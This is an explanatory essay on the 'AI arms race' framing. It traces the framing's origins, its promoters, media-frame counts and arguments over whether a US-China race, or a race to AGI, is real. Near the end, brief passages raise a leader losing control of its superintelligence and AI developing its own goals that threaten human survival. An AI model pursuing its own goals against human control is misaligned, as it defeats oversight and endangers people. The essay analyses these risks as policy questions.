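# The AI Arms Race Framing and Its Effect on AI Ethics Initiatives

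## What is the AI arms race framing, and where did it come from?

Since the mid-2010s, politicians, company executives and journalists have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race. They usually mean a race between the United States and China, but they also use the term for competition between the companies that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI and Google. Over the same period, governments, companies and campaigners have tried to agree on how to build and use AI responsibly. The arms race framing and these efforts affect each other. A country that believes it is in a race has a reason to drop rules that might slow it down, but also a reason to want rules that would bind its rival.

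An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Before the First World War, for example, Britain and Germany each built more battleships as the other expanded its fleet. An AI race is any competition between states or firms to lead in AI, whether or not it is military. Google's rush to release a chatbot after OpenAI's ChatGPT took off in late 2022 was part of an AI race but not an arms race.

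The arms race framing is the practice of describing AI development as a contest that one side must win, whether or not a real race exists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation into the people who promoted this language, reports a clear example from January 2025. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

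Under the criteria that Cappella and Jamieson set out in 1997, which *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) restates, a media frame has recognisable ideas and wording, appears often in journalism, differs clearly from other frames, and is visible to people other than the researcher. The arms race framing does well on wording, at least, because its vocabulary is distinctive enough that researchers have tracked it by counting keywords.

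Two terms from international relations help explain how arms race talk could have effects. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel threatened and respond in kind. If one navy gives its ships AI to shoot down missiles faster, a neighbour may worry that those ships can now attack without fear of reprisal, and order the same system. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified, as when a minister argues that a data centre should skip its environmental review because the country's survival depends on AI. Neither requires exaggeration, though a speaker who securitises an issue may be wrong about the threat.

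An ethics initiative is an organised attempt to set norms for AI. These initiatives include principles, guidelines, company commitments, declarations, and laws with ethical aims. A company's published promise not to build AI for weapons is one example.

### Three contests under one name

In *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, Diehl and Lambach (2022), two researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt, object that the phrase "AI arms race" mixes three separate debates. The first is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack. The second is about broader competition over a general-purpose technology, and the third is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. Diehl and Lambach reserve "arms race" for states that push each other to seek military superiority.

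People who use the framing switch between roughly three versions, and winning means something different in each. In the military version, armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command, and the prize is an advantage in war. In the economic version, countries compete for market share, skilled people and the power to set technical standards. This competition has no end point, and the runner-up can still do very well. In the third version, the race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The fear is that whoever gets there first will hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and second place might then be worth nothing. If one accepts the premises of the AGI version, the case for giving up a safeguard to save three months is much stronger there than in the economic version.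 A speaker who switches versions without saying so uses the urgency of one argument to support another.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition further, into at least five races between the United States and China. These include one to bring AI into national security organisations, another to bring it into the economy, and a third to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country could lead in some races and trail in others.

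It also matters who is competing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers and staff whatever the US and Chinese governments did. A US law can hold every American firm to the same standard, so that none loses ground to another by complying, but it does little to restrain a firm in China. An executive who talks about racing China is therefore pointing to the competitor that domestic law has the most trouble reaching. Diehl and Lambach add that the United States is not a single player, because government ambition and private innovation are fairly separate there, much more so than in China.

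### From a warning to a strategy

The phrase "AI arms race" spread early among people who wanted to prevent such a race and saw the danger of one as a reason for restraint. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. In 2014, the AI specialist Steve Omohundro warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons was already taking place, and the states party to a UN convention on conventional weapons began discussing these weapons. An open letter in 2015 warned of a "global AI arms race".

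In 2014 the Pentagon began discussing a Third Offset Strategy, the idea that new technology, with AI at its centre, could preserve American military superiority as rivals caught up with the US in older weapons. Robert Work, one of the strategy's architects, had run the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with close ties to the US arms industry. Diehl and Lambach single out the think tank for promoting the term "AI arms race" in the capital's policy circles.

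In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ian Hogarth, in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, called this a "Sputnik Moment" for China. Sixty million people watched the match live. It also drew the Chinese military's attention, and workshops followed on its implications for command and decision-making in war.

American accounts of the race with China tend to start a year later, on 20 July 2017, when China's State Council (its cabinet) released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan uses competitive language from its opening paragraphs. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants to build a first-mover advantage and "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, with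 a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan; to lead the world in some technologies by 2025, with an industry above 400 billion yuan; and to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry above a trillion yuan.

Foreign readers have paid less attention to the rest of the document. The State Council presents the race as one that others started. It says the major developed countries had already made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China had to respond. It concedes that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and top talent. National defence is one of several topics in the plan, much of which concerns industry, an ageing population, health care and public administration. The plan also sets goals for ethical norms and regulation for each of its three target years, so the founding text of the China race is, at least on paper,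 an ethics initiative as well.

Diehl and Lambach report that Chinese military circles often discuss an AI "arms race" and that the term "intelligentized warfare" appears in the country's Five-Year Plan. But Beijing has talked of both competition and cooperation throughout. In 2018, for example, Xi Jinping called for more international cooperation in basic AI research.

The plan drew a strong reaction in the United States. Transformer cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the country as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". On 8 August, Wired ran a headline about a "New Global Arms Race" among superpowers.

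The language was already in circulation when Vladimir Putin supplied its most famous line. In a lesson for the first day of the Russian school year, 1 September 2017, he said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". More than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). People usually quote only that line, but *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (Associated Press, 2017) also reports him saying that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and that Russia would share its know-how with other nations. Taken together, his remarks are at least as much a warning against domination as a bid for it, although he also predicted wars that would end once one side's drones had destroyed the other's. Russia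 was in no position to win such a contest anyway. Diehl and Lambach judge it uncompetitive worldwide because it lacks research strength and money.

Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted from these events that governments would come to treat AI as their most important area of policy, and that an accelerating arms race would lead them to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He used "arms race" mainly as a metaphor for a competition in which the value of what one side creates depends partly on its strength relative to the other, and to a lesser extent literally, for autonomous weapons and cyberattack. His essay contains all three versions of the framing: the country that invests most effectively might end up the richest, the one that invests earliest might gain military supremacy, and more general AI might speed up science so much that its owner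 would pull ahead in everything. Hogarth also thought that the race could bring AGI sooner. He predicted this nationalism without approving of it, calling it "a dangerous path" and hoping that countries would later come to treat AI as a global public good.

In April 2019 the New Statesman (2019) reported his prediction alongside the view of Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, that the two powers were locked in an AI arms race. European officials also adopted this language. Diehl and Lambach quote the EU in 2019 on catching up with the frontrunners "in the so-called race for AI supremacy", and cite Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, as saying that the arms race had already begun.

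### The National Security Commission's report

The framing came closest to official American doctrine in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had chartered the commission in August 2018 through the annual defence authorisation act, and the commission spent two years on the report, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021). Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, who was associated with the Third Offset Strategy, was vice chair. Its 15 members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

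In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They argued that the country had to win a technological competition that was sharpening its wider rivalry with China. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion more for chip manufacturing. They foresaw federal spending in the hundreds of billions. NSCAI's *Final Report* recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

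The report qualifies its race framing. The commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy is unlike the race to the moon because AI is not a single breakthrough. Schmidt and Work wanted countries to "race together" on goals such as discovering vaccines. The commission also advised against a full break with China, saying the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all technology trade, a point highlighted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*.

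The competition also shapes how the report treats ethics. Schmidt and Work describe "a values competition", in which China's use of AI for surveillance and repression is the example to avoid and democracies must build privacy protection into their own systems. The commissioners asked for stronger oversight of government AI at home. They also wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They rejected a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor currently in the country's interests. The strategy favoured norms that distinguished the United States from China or bound both countries, but not one that would have deprived the United States of a capability.

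Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two of the sixteen chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The abstentions dealt with the most direct conflicts, but the commission asking for a large rise in government spending on AI still included executives from companies likely to gain from it.

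### The turn to AGI

The AGI version of the framing is older than ChatGPT. Transformer, drawing on The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

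According to Transformer, three beliefs gained ground in Washington after ChatGPT's release in November 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting dominance. Combined with the rivalry with China, these beliefs implied a policy of denying China the advanced chips it would need. The Biden administration had already imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but Transformer traces those controls partly to an earlier worry about AGI among officials and the researchers around them.

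Two essays published in 2024 brought the argument to a wider public. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied countries scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Aschenbrenner's argument closely fits the definition of securitisation, since it uses a threat to survival to justify an exceptional measure.

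The second Trump administration still spoke of a "race" but redefined what winning meant. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, described victory as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling American chips to China can count as winning, but to someone who thinks the race is to AGI, those sales look like arming the opponent.

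### How common is the framing?

In August 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Mainframes*, an attempt to measure this language. *Mainframes* searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the US defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It recorded a "competition frame" wherever an article described AI development as a race between two or more actors, which could be governments or companies. The phrases that counted included "arms race", "Sputnik Moment", "supremacy in Europe", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry".

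They then coded each use of the frame as motivation, explanation or critique. Motivation meant invoking the race to change the status quo, as a senator might when asking for a bigger research budget. Explanation meant using the race to describe the state of the world, and critique meant attacking the frame itself. Explanation was the most common, but motivation and critique took a growing share, and both were more frequent in Defense One, which mixes opinion and analysis with its news, than in Reuters. The people who used the frame to motivate came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad. China's government is not on that list, but three English-language outlets are a poor source for how it uses the frame to motivate people.

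The number of articles with the frame kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan and Putin's remark. This suggests that journalists were writing about AI as a contest before China became the obvious opponent. The share fell partly because AI coverage as a whole grew even faster, and the category is broad enough to count a story about firms competing for engineers the same as one about killer drones. The peak therefore does not show that talk of a US-China arms race was at its height in 2015 or that it faded afterwards.

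These findings came from only three outlets, two of them American and written for specialists, and CSET called them provisional. For *Contending Frames*, the same team (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) then searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame appeared 1,702 times, compared with 688 for AI as a destroyer of jobs, 670 for AI as an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. Its share of AI articles again peaked in 2015, when killer robots were almost as prominent, then fell and levelled out. In 2020 it was 1.3%.

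That is a small number for something that people call dominant. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames; many were routine business reporting. The count is probably too low, though. When the researchers checked 250 of the articles without a frame, they found six that arguably had one. Six sounds negligible, but at that rate the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame would hide some 2,900 more cases, nearly as many as the 3,207 articles in which the search found any frame at all. (A sample of 250 cannot pin this down, and the misses cover all four frames.)

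In the wider study, much of the language concerned business. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations named in articles with the competition frame, US government bodies 17%, and foreign governments barely 1%. About three in ten uses of the frame came from press-release wires, where companies publish their own announcements. Because those wires supplied over 40% of all the AI articles, the frame was less common in companies' announcements than in the rest of the press.

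The search covered only English-language material from US sources, left out The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and ended two years before ChatGPT's release. No comparable count seems to exist for the period when the AGI version of the framing became common, so claims that the framing has spread since then are based on examples.

### Who has promoted it, and why

Transformer has collected many examples. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is one of the organisations it describes as having shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET.

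Companies facing regulation stood to gain lighter rules from the arms race framing. Testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Lobbyists later used this argument against particular bills. Defence contractors stood to gain sales. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This doesn't prove that the rhetoric led to the contracts or the larger budget request,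 since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

In its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in arguing for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument for sacrificing regulation to the race persists because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. Politicians and officials also get results from it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

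Companies with different interests present opposing policies on export controls as the way to win the AI race. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants the controls tightened.

Many of the people involved probably believe what they say, as Transformer acknowledges, and having an interest in a claim does not make it false. Sincerity is hard to judge from outside. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, but he could have done this whether or not he believed what he wrote. Cases in which the incentives changed are more informative. Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese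 competitors, which looks opportunistic. Biden's senior officials seem more sincere. In January 2025, when the administration was about to leave office and had little left to promote, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with them came back to China.

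## Is there really an AI arms race?

People who gain from the arms race framing may still be right that there is an arms race. That depends on whether the competition is mainly military, whether each side builds in response to the other, whether anyone can win, and how long a lead lasts. For the military and economic versions of the framing, budgets and release dates provide much of the answer. The AGI version depends on technological predictions that nobody can check yet.

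### Is the competition mainly military?

In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an issue on the global competition over AI. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, called her contribution "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one". Mecklin (2019) wrote in the issue's introduction, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, that the comparison with the nuclear arms race is misleading because AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military.

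In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that AI is not a weapon in the way that a missile or a tank is, and compares it with electricity and the internal combustion engine. Scharre is a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that had helped to spread the term "AI arms race". He thinks AI might still affect military power, as industrialisation did. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person while Russia's rose by 7%, and Europe's economic lead over the rest of the world later became a military one. A country that wanted this kind of advantage would mostly need to get AI into its factories and hospitals.

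Scharre then tests military spending against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. The growth must come from military competition rather than domestic causes. The rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace thought that defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10%, and sometimes 20 to 25%, in an arms race. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on rivalry and capabilities, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share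 at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can put the technology to use.

The spending argument is weak because it compares different measures. Wallace's threshold is a growth rate for a country's whole military budget, while Scharre's figure is AI's share of the American military budget. AI spending alone would meet the threshold, since the Pentagon's AI budget request grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024. That doesn't prove there is an arms race either, because spending on new technologies often grows quickly from a small base. The figures do suggest that AI was too small a part of American military spending to be driving it. Wallace's definition also requires a figure for China, which Scharre doesn't give.

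The competition has become more military since he wrote. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame notes that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Chatham House (2026) lists the growth of dual-use AI, which has civilian and military applications, among the pressures pushing more countries to develop their own AI.

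Even so, it may be a mistake to look for a single AI arms race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) describes several overlapping competitions, in nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and air warfare, that AI is intensifying. This seems the best description of the military side, because it allows for a real arms race in drones, for example, without implying that a chatbot company or a hospital's scheduling software is part of it.

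### Does each side build in response to the other?

Scharre thinks the competition is better described as a security dilemma than an arms race, because a security dilemma can leave both sides worse off even if neither spends much. He gives the example of the First World War, when fears about French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. With AI, he worries most about speed. If one side automates its defences to react faster, the other has to do the same, until battles move too quickly for people to control. He is willing to call this an arms race in the biological sense, like the one between predators and prey.

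There is some evidence that states are responding to each other. China's planners presented their 2017 plan as a reply to other countries' strategies, and the National Security Commission presented its recommendations as a reply to China. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It also notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts at Fudan University described the American position as ambivalent, because US companies want to sell China their second-tier chips while officials worry about what Chinese engineers could do with them. This ambivalence suggests that the US government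 is not sure it is in an arms race.

Much of the responding to rivals happens between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

### A "geopolitical innovation race"

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) proposes "geopolitical innovation race" as an alternative to "arms race". Economists already speak of innovation races, but that term leaves out the rivalry between states, while "arms race" overstates it. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter's German summary of the research, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, reports that earlier critics had objected to "arms race" because it makes states seem to care only about security and the international system seem purely competitive. One of these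 critics was the philosopher Peter Asaro, in *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019).

The researchers analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, looking at four things.

- Payoffs. In an arms race one side's gain is the other's loss. The strategies waver between that view and the idea that everyone can gain, with the EU leaning towards cooperation and the United States towards relative advantage.
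- Actors. An arms race is between states that each act as a unit. In the strategies, governments steer networks of companies, universities and agencies, and they do it differently: China links ministries, provinces and leading firms, while the United States praises its free market.
- Motives. Governments want prosperity and status from AI as well as security.
- The technology. Weapons do appear, including "killer bees" in one Chinese document, but governments mostly describe AI as a key technology for the whole economy and leave its meaning open.

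This is good evidence of how governments present their aims but weaker evidence of what they do, because strategy papers are partly promotional. It is also getting old, since the strategies that Schmid and colleagues cite in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. They found that all three governments treated AI more as a tool of national interest than as a superintelligence. In 2024, by contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Schmid and colleagues also note that the American government and industry have moved closer together under the second Trump administration.

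### Is there a finish line?

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration compared competition in AI to the space race and said that America must win this one too. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, argues that the space race had a clear end, when someone planted a flag on the Moon. In military AI, countries keep accumulating capabilities, and the leader gets only a temporary advantage. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who want this should say so.

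Arbel and Tokson find even less of a finish line in the economy. Social networks become more useful as more people join, which helps the first big one stay on top, but AI models show little of this effect. Many users switch to whatever is cheaper or more convenient, and the leading companies change places in the rankings every month. Arbel and Tokson admit that both sides have strong arguments about whether some company will eventually find a lasting advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) had raised a more basic objection, that nobody had explained what it would mean for a country to be "better" at a set of methods used for everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies.

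AGI could be a finish line, but only if reaching it first stopped others from reaching it or left them nothing to gain by doing so. Otherwise it would resemble the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States did.

### How long does a lead last?

AI companies have found it hard to keep their discoveries to themselves. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its models on ones that Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had built its models. Companies can also train a model on the answers of another company's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, through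 more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that this would help. OpenAI said little about how it built the model, but the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which could do the same kind of reasoning. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often makes its followers speed up too.

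The example shows that a lead can be short, but four months probably underestimates OpenAI's lead, because it is the time between two public releases. OpenAI must have had the method in-house for a while before September, and it had announced o1's successor by the time R1 came out. The case also does not show that the United States would have kept a longer lead by going more slowly, since DeepSeek might have found the method anyway, a little later.

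Michael Horowitz gave a more general reason to expect short leads in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Unlike stealth technology, which has a fundamentally military purpose, AI comes largely from companies and universities. If the algorithms armies want are close to the ones shops and banks use, armies everywhere will get them sooner. The record since then mostly supports his argument. In 2026 The Wire China described two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as state of the art, and their release as a "shock" to people who thought Chinese developers had fallen far behind.

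Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on advanced chips. They attribute these leads to the factories, money and unwritten know-how involved, and say that AI depends more on ideas, which spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. That is only partly true, because companies train and run the most advanced models on chips made with this same kind of lithography. How long an American lead lasts therefore depends on how much of it comes from hardware rather than ideas. Arbel and Tokson more or less accept this, since they say policymakers might reasonably seek a sustainable lead through chips, data centres and power stations, though they think China may have the advantage in electricity.

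### The case that a lead could become permanent

People who believe in the AGI race can accept nearly all of this history. They claim that the future will be different because AI will at some point do AI research. Each generation of systems would then help build a better one more quickly, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they think the early stages of this process may already be visible in how much AI companies rely on AI to write their code.

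Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship with that advantage could last indefinitely. He therefore wanted the United States to stay well ahead, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety, and then to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume that China would not attack first, that Washington could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that an American government in this position would care about safety.

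Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think the race is real. (Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission, and Alexandr Wang bought the newspaper advertisement about the AI war.) They argue that advanced AI turns capital into labour, so a country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. They also distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but the rivals would still have a nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could remove that deterrent too, for example by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile.

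Their conclusion differs from Aschenbrenner's. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that gets close to a strategic monopoly, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the situation between the leading powers. On this view, the race is real, but a state that tried to win it outright would probably fail. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is so dependable. They think cyberattacks might not be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, although they don't rule it out if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

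Whether a small lead in AI becomes a durable advantage depends on how fast progress is compared with the delay between competitors, and on whether the leader can do something irreversible before progress levels off. Arbel and Tokson say that a self-improving AI would secure a durable advantage only if its progress were exponential, and they doubt that it would be, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. This condition is not quite right, because exponential progress can produce either a small lead or a large one. Suppose that two countries follow the same exponential path and one is always four months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is always about 26% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader is always 16 times as capable.

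Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of ordinary progress. That is a big advantage but perhaps not a decisive one, since a lead of decades in stealth aircraft has not let the United States dominate other nuclear powers. A four-month lead would be decisive only if progress were far faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, or if it brought a specific breakthrough against nuclear weapons.

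Experts disagree about the second possibility. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors access to destructive capabilities.

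For first place to be worth everything and second place nothing, then, several things have to be true together:

- AGI arrives fairly soon and speeds up AI research enough to turn months into an enormous lead.
- The leader's methods don't leak, to spies or anyone else, while this is happening.
- The leader can neutralise a nuclear-armed rival before that rival attacks it or sabotages its data centres.
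- The leader stays in control of its own superintelligence.

If any one of these is false, the prize is much smaller than Aschenbrenner believed. Sceptics who accept that AGI is near must assume that at least one of the others would not hold for the leader. Past leaks are decent evidence for that, although an AI company that took security as seriously as a nuclear weapons laboratory might leak much less. Nobody has direct evidence about how superintelligence would affect nuclear deterrence.

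### Is China racing to AGI?

A country might also be racing alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this and agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. An article in Transformer reaches a similar conclusion, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support.

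The Chinese documents are better evidence. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, deals with spreading AI through the economy, and Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this approach suits a country with strong industry, plenty of industrial data and fewer advanced chips. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI in the American style would need. In *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), written just before a September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, Jim VandeHei of Axios still found Beijing preoccupied with control and adoption.

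Funding is further evidence of this, though the comparisons are rough. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do aim for AGI, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for AI from their other businesses. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of creating AGI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and robotics instead, partly because they have no choice.

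Other analysts think Beijing is pursuing both adoption and AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025, describes the two as a single state project. It cites Wu Yongming, chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's ambitions are not government policy, just as Sam Altman's are not. But The Wire China's article on the new models fairly counters the sceptics by noting that analysts had wrongly taken Beijing's interest in adoption to mean that Chinese companies were not working at the frontier.

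Beijing has paid more attention to AGI in 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan, released in March, as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The wording is cautious, committing the country only to explore ways of developing it. In July Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, one specialist heard mostly familiar themes: integrating AI into the economy, robots and other physical AI, and keeping the technology under human control.

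The Chinese state now has closer ties to at least one leading AI company. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation that rests on the expectation of government support. But it also found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", a much more modest goal than a superintelligence that dominates the world.

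The strongest sign of a shift came in November, when Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, although Wu's remark suggests at least one exception.

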